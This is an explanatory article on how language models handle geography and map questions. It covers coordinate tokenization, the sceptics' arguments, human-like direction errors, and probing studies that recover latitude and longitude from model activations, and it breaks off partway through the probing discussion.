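# Why Language Models Struggle with Maps and Spatial Reasoning

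## What geography and map questions ask of a language model

A language model is a computer system trained to predict text. The models behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini learned from text that is full of geography, and they can name the capital of nearly any country. Yet they make mistakes when they read maps and when they answer questions about distance, direction, routes and containment (which place lies inside which). These mistakes matter in practice because developers now build the models into navigation and travel-planning software. They also bear on how much any system can learn about the layout of the world from descriptions of it.

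*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), a set of 57,800 test questions on coordinates and places, gives "Is Portland north or south of Toronto?" as an example of what people might ask. The answer depends on which Portland the person means. Portland, Oregon, at about 45.5° N, is some 200 km further north than Toronto, at about 43.65° N. Portland, Maine, is level with Toronto for practical purposes. Its usual reference point (43.6472° N) is roughly 600 metres further south than Toronto's (43.6525° N), but a pier on its waterfront is further north than Toronto's reference point. A model answers well if it asks which Portland the person means or covers both. Truong and colleagues describe a model that confused two places with the same name, taking "Rye" for the English town when the question was about Rye in Australia.

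A model could answer a geography question by recalling a sentence. If its training text included the remark that Portland, Oregon, is further north than Toronto, the model can repeat it. This is geographic recall, and it requires no knowledge of where anything is. Without such a sentence, the model may rely on a looser association. Atlas Obscura points out that Canada is often shorthand for "north". However, the eastern part of the border dips well below the 49th parallel, and Toronto lies in that dip. Someone who assumes Portland is south of Toronto because Toronto is in Canada and Portland is in the United States will be wrong about Portland, Oregon. The same answer is correct for Portland, Maine, but only by 600 metres.

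People make this kind of mistake too. *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) describes an experiment in which most participants placed Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Maine touches Canada and Oregon does not. The experiment comes from Stevens and Coupe, who proposed in *Distortions in judged spatial relations* (1978) that people store the relation between two places directly only when both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state, and otherwise infer it from the positions of the larger units.

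A model can also answer by retrieving each city's latitude and checking which is larger. This method works for pairs of cities that no writer ever compared, and it counts as spatial reasoning because the answer comes from the cities' positions. One decimal place is enough for Oregon, but for Maine both latitudes round to 43.65, so the model needs to use more digits or call it a tie.

The model could also read a map by finding the two labelled dots and checking which is higher on the page. That works if north is at the top and lines of latitude are level. Many maps of North America use a conic projection, which bends those lines upward towards the left and right edges. On such a map, centred on the middle of the continent, Portland, Maine, sits visibly higher than Toronto without being further north.

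### How names, coordinates and maps reach a model

Before a model processes any of this information, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, pieces such as a word fragment or a few digits, and gives each piece an ID number. The model then looks up a long list of numbers for each ID, called its embedding, and works with those lists. Roberts, Han and Albanie explain in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) that tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, so common strings end up as single tokens and rare ones as several fragments. A rare town name will usually become several tokens. Tokenization doesn't depend on where a place is, so both Portlands produce the same token or tokens, and the model has only the surrounding words to distinguish them.

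Coordinates lose more information, because tokenizers also split numbers. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 split numbers into groups of up to three digits, while Gemini 2.5 Pro splits them into single digits. Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer for its Claude models, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) inferred part of it by lengthening a number one digit at a time and tracking the token count. The count rose at the first, fourth, seventh and later digits at the same interval, which fits groups of three starting from the left.

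Under a three-digit scheme, the latitude 43.653 is split into the tokens "43", "." and "653". Suppose one source gives Toronto's latitude as 43.65 and another gives Portland, Maine's as 43.647. The digits after the point become the tokens "65" and "647". As a whole number, 647 is far larger than 65, but 43.647 is the smaller latitude. To compare the latitudes correctly, the model must have learned how place value works after a decimal point.

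Nearby coordinates may differ in several tokens while distant ones share many, as Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. The latitudes 43.999 and 44.001 are about 220 metres apart, but the decimal point can be the only token they share. Changing the N in "43.653° N" to an S moves the location about 9,700 km.

It is less clear how much harm the splitting does. Reddy and colleagues found that arithmetic accuracy fell as the number of tokens per digit rose, though much of their material used scripts in which a single digit can take several tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models did better at arithmetic with one token per digit than with several digits grouped into a token. But *Language Models Compare Quantities Using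 Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found similar patterns of behaviour in Qwen3, which mostly takes numbers character by character, and Olmo3, which mostly uses three-digit groups. Splitting probably makes comparison harder to learn, but it is unlikely to fully explain errors about latitude.

A language model trained only on text cannot see a map. A vision-language model also takes images, which it receives as a grid of small squares called patches. This approach goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which showed that a transformer, the type of network used in language models, could classify pictures presented as a sequence of patches. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels for current Claude models, and OpenAI gives 32 by 32 for GPT-6 Astra.

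A colour patch of 28 by 28 pixels holds 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers. In the standard design, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) sets out, the system turns patch number *j* into a vector like this:

$$z_j = W x_j + b + p_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of pixel values, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $p_j$ encodes where in the picture the patch sits. Further layers process these vectors together. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the open model Qwen 2.5 VL, the results then enter the language model's context alongside the words, like any other token embeddings. Unlike a written coordinate, a patch comes with its position in the picture attached, but the model still has to convert that into a position on the Earth.

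Small lettering on a map can lose detail when a model processes the image. The newest Claude models shrink a map of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449, which reduces letters 12 pixels high to 8 pixels. Older Claude models shrink it to 1,456 by 819, which reduces the same letters to under 5 pixels. GPT-6 Astra can take the full-size image on one setting and reduces it on others. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, averages each block of three by three patches into one vector, according to Google's *Vision understanding* guide. A town's dot, its name and the river beside it may all fall in one block, or the name may run across several patches with the dot in another. The model has to match each name to its dot, a step known as label binding.

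### Landmark, route and survey knowledge

In 1975, the psychologists Siegel and White proposed that people learn a new environment in three stages. *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task* (Kim and Bock, 2020) summarises their proposal. Landmark knowledge is memory for distinctive things along the way, such as a bakery or a petrol station. Route knowledge is the sequence of turns that connects them. Survey knowledge is a layout of the whole area, independent of where the person is standing, which lets them find shortcuts and routes they have never taken.

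The evidence for three kinds of spatial knowledge is stronger than the evidence that people acquire them in stages. Kim and Bock had 60 adults walk the same three routes through a virtual city ten times on a treadmill. After each round, the participants had to recognise junctions, put them in order, draw the turns, and draw lines from one destination towards the others. Scores for all three kinds of knowledge rose from the first round on, whereas the stage theory predicts that survey knowledge comes last. This result applies to learning by walking, and other ways of learning may differ. Truong and colleagues cite experiments by Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth in which studying a map favoured survey knowledge and moving through the place favoured route knowledge.

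Language models learn in neither way, but their training text contains traces of all three kinds of knowledge. A guidebook describes a waterfront, driving directions list the turns to reach it, and an encyclopedia gives the coordinates. So a model with good landmark knowledge may still lack survey knowledge. When people ask whether a model has a map, or map-like knowledge, they usually mean survey knowledge, a grasp of the layout from which the model can derive relations that no text stated. Researchers disagree about whether models get this from text.

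### The kinds of task

Tests of language models differ in what they give the model to work with.

| Kind of task | Example | Where an error can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Question from memory | Is Portland, Oregon, north of Toronto? | A missing fact, a confused name, faulty reasoning |
| Question over given coordinates | How far is 43.65° N, 79.38° W from 43.65° N, 70.17° W? | Calculation |
| Question about a map image | Which of these two towns is nearer the river? | Seeing, label binding, reasoning |
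| Drawing a map | Sketch the Great Lakes and mark Toronto. | Knowledge of the layout, or the drawing itself |

Questions over given coordinates are useful because they take recall out of the problem. The prompt contains correct positions and relations (supplied facts), and the model only has to reason. That may still be demanding. The great-circle distance, the shortest distance between two points along the surface of a globe, follows from the haversine formula, which Truong and colleagues use for their correct answers:

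$$d = 2R\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2}+\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}}$$

Here $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the two latitudes, $\Delta\varphi$ and $\Delta\lambda$ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and $R$ is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. For Toronto and Portland, Maine, the formula gives about 740 km. A model that treated a degree of longitude as equal in length to a degree of latitude would get about 1,020 km, which is too high because lines of longitude converge towards the poles. The distance by road is a network distance, which can't be computed from the coordinates of the two cities alone.

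A question such as "Which city is at 41.12° N, 8.65° W?" doesn't belong in this category. It supplies coordinates, but the model can answer only if it remembers what is there.

When a test uses a map image of real places, a model can answer from memory instead of reading the map. For example, it hardly needs the map to answer whether Toronto is north of Lake Ontario. A correct answer is then weak evidence of map reading, so the tester needs a map whose contents the model could not have learned beforehand.

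When a language model is asked to draw a map, it matters which system produces the image. Anthropic says Claude can read images but not generate them, so it has to draw by writing coordinates or code that another program turns into a picture. GPT-6 Astra can pass the request to one of OpenAI's separate image models. If the resulting map puts Toronto on the wrong shore of Lake Ontario, the image model may have made the error, and the map may be little evidence of what the language model knows.

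### Four tests of understanding a map

"Understanding a map" can refer to several abilities, and a model may have some without the others. The least demanding is recalling facts, such as the latitude of Portland, Maine (about 43.65° N). A model can do this by memorizing a long list of unconnected statements.

Holding a consistent layout requires more, because all of a model's answers must fit one map, though that map need not be accurate. If a model puts Portland, Oregon, north of Toronto and Toronto north of Boston, it should also put Portland north of Boston. It should give the same distance from Toronto to Boston as from Boston to Toronto. People do not reliably meet this standard. Tversky reports that they judge an ordinary building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark is to the building, and she doubts that anyone carries a single coherent map in their head. Inconsistent answers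 from a model are therefore poor evidence that it has no spatial knowledge.

Computing over the layout means deriving an answer that isn't in the training text, such as the distance between two small towns that no one has written about together, or a detour around a closed bridge. The model needs both the positions and a working method. A failure could come from either, so testers compare the model's answers from memory with its answers to the same questions when the facts are supplied.

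The remaining test is applying the skill to an unfamiliar map, where recall doesn't help. The map may show an invented town or part of a real city that the tester left out of the training data. Chu and colleagues give the example of a model trained on descriptions of several homes near a beach. If it describes one of those homes as "a short walk from the beach", it may only be repeating what it learned. To write a fitting description of a location in a neighbouring area that the training data left out, it must have learned something about where the places are in relation to each other.

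## The case that text gives models associations and no map

Sceptics accept that language models have absorbed a great deal of what people write about places. They deny that this adds up to survey knowledge. No single author sets out the whole argument, but put together from several of them it goes like this:

1. A text-only model learns by predicting the next token, so it has nothing to learn from except the wording of its training text.
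2. That text contains what people say about places. Writers leave out relations that seem too obvious to state, and most pairs of places never come up together.
3. Text is a one-dimensional sequence, with one word after another. A layout has two dimensions or more, and putting it into words loses much of it.
4. The model therefore acquires correlations between place names and the words that tend to appear near them.
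5. Correlations work for questions that people have already written about. They are unreliable for other questions, which a map would also cover.

On this view, a model trained on text has associations about places but no map, and it will fail on questions nobody has written about.

In *Muddles about Models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of Chicago and Milwaukee, which often appear together in sentences about the Great Lakes. A model could learn from those sentences that the two cities are near each other without learning which is further north.

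The argument doesn't show that a model can't learn what writers leave out. Ten thousand towns make nearly 50 million pairs, and writers have compared very few of them. But the latitude and longitude of each town, 20,000 numbers in all, are enough to calculate the direction and great-circle distance between every pair, and the training text contains many such numbers. A list of coordinates is also a one-dimensional sequence, and anyone can plot it on graph paper to make a map. So the sceptics also need to show that training a model to predict tokens produces only correlations, which is a question for experiments.

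### The octopus argument

The best-known version of the argument is about meaning in general. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

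The octopus handles small talk well, but one day A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can only send a vague, encouraging reply. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between the words and what the speaker intends to communicate.

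This argument is weaker when applied to maps. Suppose A and B often mention that the stream is north of the camp and that the cave is west of the stream. An octopus that is good enough at patterns might correctly predict what B would say about the way from the camp to the cave. It would not know what a stream or north is, but it would have the relations right, and answering questions about distance and direction requires only those relations. Again, whether a pattern learner would get that far needs to be tested.

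### Marcus on correlations and world models

Marcus wrote his 2023 essay in reply to Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had decoded the positions of cities from a model's activations. He does not dispute their result. He points out that researchers had already recovered rough geography from text in 2009 and 2017 with simpler methods, and he says that such a correlation is "no substitute for a map".

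For Marcus, a map is something a system can use. His colleague Ernest Davis suggested checking whether a model uses the decoded positions when it gives distances. Marcus's own example comes from a website that generates maps of fantasy worlds. He doubts that a model could look at one and work out whether a traveller from the Kingdom of Lendokia to the Herheimian Empire must pass through the Yeorian Trade Company.

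His 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argues more broadly that language models lack world models, which he defines as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of things in the world. These representations may be incomplete and partly wrong, but they have to be dependable. One of his examples is an ant, which keeps track of its position as it wanders and can then head straight home.

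Most of the essay is about chess. Language models open well because the training text is full of standard openings. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, few of them ever written down, and the models begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but one of his readers sent him a game in which it tried to do that. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of 2025, to make an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another. If geography works the same way, a model should do well on famous pairs of cities and badly on pairs of obscure towns.

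Marcus combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, about how the systems are built, is that nobody can point to a place inside a language model that stores all its information about a person, as one can with a database. This would be true even of a model that answered every geography question correctly. The second is that models never form a reliable representation of anything from their training data. Good answers about unfamiliar places would be evidence against this second claim, and Marcus grants one possible exception, a model trained on the board game Othello. Some of the disagreement about maps comes from treating the two claims as one.

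### LeCun on the limits of language

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, attribute the problem to language itself. They argue that every way of representing the world keeps some information and discards the rest. Language is good at naming separate objects and stating relations between them, but poor at conveying irregular shapes and movement, which pictures, graphs and maps convey easily. A visitor can get around New York by following coloured lines on a map, with hardly a word of explanation. They conclude that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence.

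Their account implies, though they don't say so, that a text-only model should do better at directions between towns than at coastlines, winding rivers and borders. Language works well for relations between separate objects, such as "Reno is north-west of San Diego", but badly for irregular shapes such as the coast of Norway. Parts of the essay are also out of date. It describes language models as remembering roughly a paragraph, whereas current ones can take in whole books.

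LeCun still held this view in 2026. At a conference in Paris in July, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He was comparing how much each learns, which matters less for maps than for physical skills. A four-year-old has seen a great deal of the world but can't say which of two foreign cities is further north, because people learn that from maps, books and lessons.

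LeCun's idea of a world model also differs from Marcus's. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he defined it as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. For a town, that would mean knowing where you would end up if you turned left at the bakery. A system could do this one junction at a time, with route knowledge alone. Marcus asks for a lasting record of where things are, which is closer to survey knowledge.

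### Li's claim covers models that see

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that was central to the development of image recognition. In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and says that representing a world is far more complex than representing language, which is a one-dimensional signal.

Her criticism would still apply to models trained on pictures as well as text. She writes that the best vision-language models rarely beat chance when they estimate distance, orientation and size, and that they cannot navigate mazes or recognise shortcuts. She attributes this to the way these models still turn their input into one- or two-dimensional sequences of tokens, which makes simple spatial tasks "unnecessarily difficult". She was describing the models of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

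This is a different claim from the argument about text, and evidence for one may not support the other. Bender and Koller restrict their conclusion to systems trained on form alone, and allow that a system might learn meaning if its training data included more than words. Browning and LeCun also write about systems trained on language alone, and they count maps among the things such systems lack. The major chatbots now accept images, so neither argument applies to them without further support. Li's argument does apply to them, and Marcus also extends his criticism to systems that generate or interpret pictures and video.

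When a text-only model gives a wrong direction from memory, the error may support the argument about text, but it isn't evidence for or against Li's claim. Li's claim may gain support if a vision-language model misreads a street plan, though that error doesn't show what a model can learn from words.

Li and LeCun both have a commercial interest in the answer. In 2024 Li co-founded World Labs, which builds world models that generate three-dimensional scenes, and her essay introduces its product, Marble. In September 2026 the company announced on its *Research & Insights* page that it was joining the chipmaker AMD. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models, and Dina reports that it raised $1 billion in its first funding round. Both had worked on machine vision for decades before founding these companies, so money is unlikely to explain their views, but their companies stand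 to gain if customers accept their claims about what language models cannot do.

Li repeated her position in June 2026. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) contrasts language models, which learn the statistical structure of text, with world models, which learn the statistical structure of space and time. The essay includes no measurements of how current language models handle spatial questions.

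Other researchers who have no world-model company to promote have made similar points this year. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum (2026) distinguishes knowing the rules of a language from thinking that combines language with other abilities, such as modelling the world. He thinks language models have the first but fall far short on the second. A Chinese overview of the field by 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, paraphrases Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying that language models make many mistakes when users upload a map and ask questions about it.

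### The Reno error in language models

If models rely on associations, they should make particular mistakes, and psychologists had already identified possible ones. The most famous comes from a 1978 study in which Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego to show the direction of Reno, Nevada, by drawing a line on a circle with north at the top. Most pointed north-east, but the correct direction is north-west. Although Nevada is mostly east of California, California slants so far to the south-east that San Diego is further east than Reno.

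Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 on this pair and 13 others. They asked whether the second city was north-east, south-east, south-west or north-west of the first, and told the models to give only the direction. Each model answered each question ten times, starting afresh each time. Fulman and colleagues expected the positions of the states, countries or continents to suggest the wrong answer for seven of the pairs, but not for the other seven.

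On the seven ordinary pairs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored 86% and Llama-2 scored 89%. On the misleading pairs, GPT-4 scored 33%, GPT-3.5 16% and Llama-2 7%. The scores for the misleading pairs, out of ten, were as follows:

| From and to | Answer scored as correct | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Delaware, to Philadelphia | North-east | 0 | 10 | 5 | North-west |
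| San Diego to Reno | North-west | 8 | 2 | 0 | North-east |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | North-east | 0 | 10 | 0 | North-west |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | South-east | 3 | 1 | 0 | North-east |
| Portland, Oregon, to Toronto | South-east | 0 | 0 | 0 | North-east |
| Monaco to Chicago | South-west | 0 | 0 | 0 | North-west |
| Rome to Philadelphia | South-west | 0 | 0 | 0 | North-west |

The last three rows are doubtful evidence, because the usual "wrong" answers are correct if direction means the starting compass bearing of the shortest route on a globe. Fulman and colleagues instead scored directions as they appear on a flat map with level lines of latitude. The shortest route between two northern cities at similar latitudes curves towards the pole, which is why flights from Rome to Philadelphia set out towards the north-west. The starting bearing for that route is about 301°, where 270° is due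 west and 315° is north-west. It is about 305° for Monaco to Chicago and about 78°, slightly north of east, for Portland to Toronto.

Models from 2023 probably didn't calculate a great-circle bearing when told to reply with only a direction. They may well have reasoned that Canada is north of the United States. But a model with an excellent grasp of the globe could have given the same answers, so these three pairs aren't enough to distinguish such a model from one that relied on the countries' relative positions.

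Without them, GPT-4 got 23 of 40 answers right, GPT-3.5 got 11 and Llama-2 got 5. The gap between these scores and those on the ordinary pairs is smaller but still large. However, it now rests on four pairs of cities, and GPT-4 was perfect on two of them and nearly always wrong on the other two. One of GPT-4's mistakes on the ordinary pairs fits the same pattern. It never got the direction from New York to Quito right, and usually answered south-east. South America is mostly south-east of North America, but Quito is further west than New York.

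Fulman and colleagues think the models were relying on associations learned from text. Their best evidence is that the models could give accurate coordinates when asked but did not seem to use them. For Portland and Toronto, GPT-4 printed the correct coordinates but still gave a direction that didn't follow from comparing the latitudes. However, a model told to give only the direction has little room to retrieve and compare two latitudes. A newer test, *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), addresses this by posing each task twice, once for a direct answer and once with written reasoning.

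For six of the seven misleading pairs, most of the models' wrong answers still put the city on the correct side along the main axis. They placed Toronto east of Portland, for example, and Chicago west of Monaco. A rough map would produce this pattern, but so would loose associations, such as one between Chicago and the west.

A related study, HeiGIT's *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models*, added Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used ten questions on this kind of error. GPT-4 scored 75%, Gemini 55%, GPT-3.5 53% and Llama-2 47%. The researchers then tested GPT-4 for three more human distortions. People underestimate distances between places in the same group, such as two towns in one state. They mentally rotate slanting coastlines and other features to align with north and south. They also imagine that neighbouring regions line up better than they do, for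 example by placing Europe directly across from the United States, although most of it is further north. GPT-4 made all three kinds of mistake. Overall, accuracy was 87% on straightforward questions and 24% on those designed to expose a distortion. Some of the pairs were the same, including Portland and Toronto, so the doubt about the globe applies here too.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores may not hold for the models of 2026. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) provides more recent evidence for the influence of associations. It tested vision-language models on the positions of objects in pictures, first with two possible answers and then with a third added. Accuracy fell far more when the added option was another spatial word than when it was an irrelevant word. An answer counted only if the model got it right with the options in every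 order, so a preference for the first or last option can't explain the difference. The picture stayed the same, which suggests that relations between the words affected the answer. This gives some support for extending the argument to models that process images, though the test covered objects in pictures and not places on the Earth.

### People who have studied maps make the same error

The obvious reply is that Stevens and Coupe's participants got Reno wrong too, though they were in San Diego and most had presumably seen a map of California. If the mistake showed that a model has no map, it would show the same about them. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* argues more generally that people have messy patterns of thought that come close to a world model when they work well, and that nobody concludes from people's blunders that they have no grasp of the world.

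Sceptics can answer that the same mistake may have different causes. Fulman and colleagues suggest three ways a model could acquire it. Writers may make the error themselves, and the model learns it from them. Writers may also simplify, for instance by describing Nevada as east of California without giving more detail. Or the model may follow an association between concepts even when it conflicts with the geography. They say that in people such errors come from mental maps, which language models do not possess. But they assume that models lack such maps, and their results would look much the same if a model stored rough positions for states and countries and fell back on those when it had to answer quickly.

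Testing models on obscure towns might help decide between these explanations. If a model copies its mistakes from human writing, it should make them mainly about places that people write about. If it infers a town's position from the state it is in, it should make them just as consistently for two small towns that no text mentions together. Fulman and colleagues tested only well-known cities. They expect models to be less accurate on smaller places and to make less consistent mistakes there.

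Models can also be compared with people on stability, which Marcus demands. GPT-3.5 placed Reno correctly in eight of ten repeats of the same question, and Llama-2 was right about Philadelphia in five of ten. A fixed map should not produce different answers to the same question. But some of this variation may arise simply because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that leans only slightly towards one answer will sometimes give another. A person who is unsure might also answer differently if asked again the next day.

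## The case that models recover a map of the Earth from text

Places that are near each other tend to appear together in text. Memphis, for example, is more likely to share a paragraph with Nashville than with Chicago. If this holds for most places, the correlations that sceptics describe contain information about distance, and distances are enough to draw a map.

The distance between two cities, such as Marcus's Chicago and Milwaukee, does not give the direction from one to the other. But only one layout fits all 1,225 distances between fifty cities, although it may be rotated or mirrored. A few sentences that state directions, such as one placing Seattle north of San Diego, would be enough to orient it correctly.

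### Maps from word counts

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried this with 50 large US cities and samples from three newspapers of the mid-1990s, each between 3 and 5 million words long. They used latent semantic analysis, which is far simpler than a language model. It counts how often each word appears in each paragraph, then compresses the counts into a list of 300 numbers for each word. Words that appear alongside similar words get similar lists, so Memphis and Nashville can have similar lists even if no paragraph mentions both. Louwerse and Zwaan compared the lists for every pair of cities, then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a flat plane with similar ones close together.

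The result was a rough map of the United States. Its correlation with the real layout, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. On the same measure, 28 students in Memphis who marked the cities on a blank sheet scored 0.56. When latitude and longitude were scored separately, the students' correlations were above 0.8 for both.

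Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which alone might have produced the effect. So Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the test on a trillion-word collection, counting only how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other. The correlation was 0.32. They also acknowledged that their method finds two dimensions but doesn't show which end is north.

A similar approach works for fictional places. In a 2012 study, Louwerse and Nick Benesh predicted the positions of places in Middle-earth from the way their names occur together in *The Lord of the Rings* (cited in Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024, *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*).

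A recent theory explains why such maps appear. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that the chance of finding two place names close together in a text depends on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij})$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that names $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of each name by itself, and $C$ is a function of the distance $d_{ij}$. If $C$ is above 1 for short distances, the names of nearby places appear together more often than they would by chance.

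Word-embedding models, simple programs that give each word a list of numbers based on the words around it, pick up the strongest patterns in these statistics. Karkada and colleagues prove that for evenly spaced points the patterns are waves across space. The strongest waves are usually the longest, so neighbouring places get similar numbers. A weighted sum of a few such waves approximates latitude or longitude. US states are not evenly spaced, so the researchers calculated the patterns for the 48 contiguous states numerically, using the distances between their centres. They found similar patterns in word embeddings and in the activations of a language model.

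The theory also weakens the sceptics' point that most pairs of places are never mentioned together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two different month names, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words tied to particular seasons, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to restore the order. The researchers argue that geography should work the same way, though this experiment covered only months.

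### Reading coordinates out of a language model

The first attempts to find such a map inside language models had modest results. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) concluded that the models encoded limited geographic information, though the larger ones did best. The largest had 345 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) repeated the search with models of up to 70 billion parameters. They assembled the names of towns, lakes, buildings, bridges and other places: 39,585 from around the world, 29,997 from the United States and 19,838 from New York City. They gave each name to a Llama-2 model, which had learned from text alone, and saved the activations at the name's last token, a list of 4,096 numbers per place in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

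They then fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict latitude, and does the same with other weights for longitude. Ridge regression finds the weights:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \alpha I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

$A$ is a table of activations with one row per place, $Y$ holds the true latitudes and longitudes, and $W$ holds the weights. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression on the right gives the best weights directly, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The predicted positions are $\hat{Y} = A\hat{W}$.

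Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe on four-fifths of the places and tested it on the rest. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position.

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
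| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

The continents were recognisable in a plot of the largest model's predictions. Predictions for New York were poor, as expected given how obscure most of the places there are, but the largest model's advantage over the smaller ones was also greatest there. Accuracy rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. A more flexible, non-linear probe raised the largest model's world score only slightly, from 0.911 to 0.926.

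### Withholding whole countries

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could score well even if the model contained no map. Suppose the activations contain only a signal for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan". The probe could learn to add France's latitude whenever the French signal is on. It would then place every French town in the middle of France, and the plot would look like a map of the world. But the probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates the researchers gave it.

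To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, then used it to predict the locations of that country's towns and landmarks. For the other two sets, they left out one US state or one New York borough at a time. For each place tested, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. A lower share is better, and random guessing gives 50%.

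For the largest model, this error rose from 7% to 16% when a country was withheld, from 12% to 19% for a state, and from 26% to 43% for a borough. So the probe kept much of its accuracy on countries and states it had never seen, but did little better than chance on unseen boroughs. Plots of the withheld countries showed that the probe tended to get their relative position right but their absolute position wrong.

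Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They call the evidence for this weak, because the model might have signals for groups of countries. A "Scandinavia" signal, for example, would help the probe place Norway even if it had been trained only on Sweden and Denmark.

### From an atlas to a globe

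Longitude is an awkward target for a linear probe because it wraps around at 180°. Fiji lies at about 178° E and Samoa at about 172° W, so they are 10 degrees apart, but the probe has to output 178 for one and −172 for the other. The probe would therefore understate the accuracy of a model that represents the globe correctly.

jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoided the problem by predicting positions in three dimensions. For a globe of radius 1, a place at latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$ has the coordinates

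$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\lambda, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\lambda, \qquad z = \sin\varphi$$

Using Gurnee and Tegmark's places and the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, jacob_drori fitted probes for the three-dimensional coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$, in which Fiji and Samoa are close together. On places held back for testing, the average error was 535 miles (about 860 km) in a straight line through the Earth, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

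That answers the objection about longitude, since the positions fit a globe without a seam in the Pacific. It doesn't show that the model stores a globe, because a probe for a flat map also works. The error also makes the model look more accurate than it is, because jacob_drori removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places before fitting the probes, after the model failed to name their country.

Both kinds of probe learn from tens of thousands of true coordinates. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) needed only a few reference places. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that software can compare texts. To find a north–south direction, they subtracted the embedding of a place at one extreme from that of a place at the other, did the same with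 a second pair, and added the two differences to get a direction $d$. Each place's score was the cosine of the angle between its embedding and $d$.

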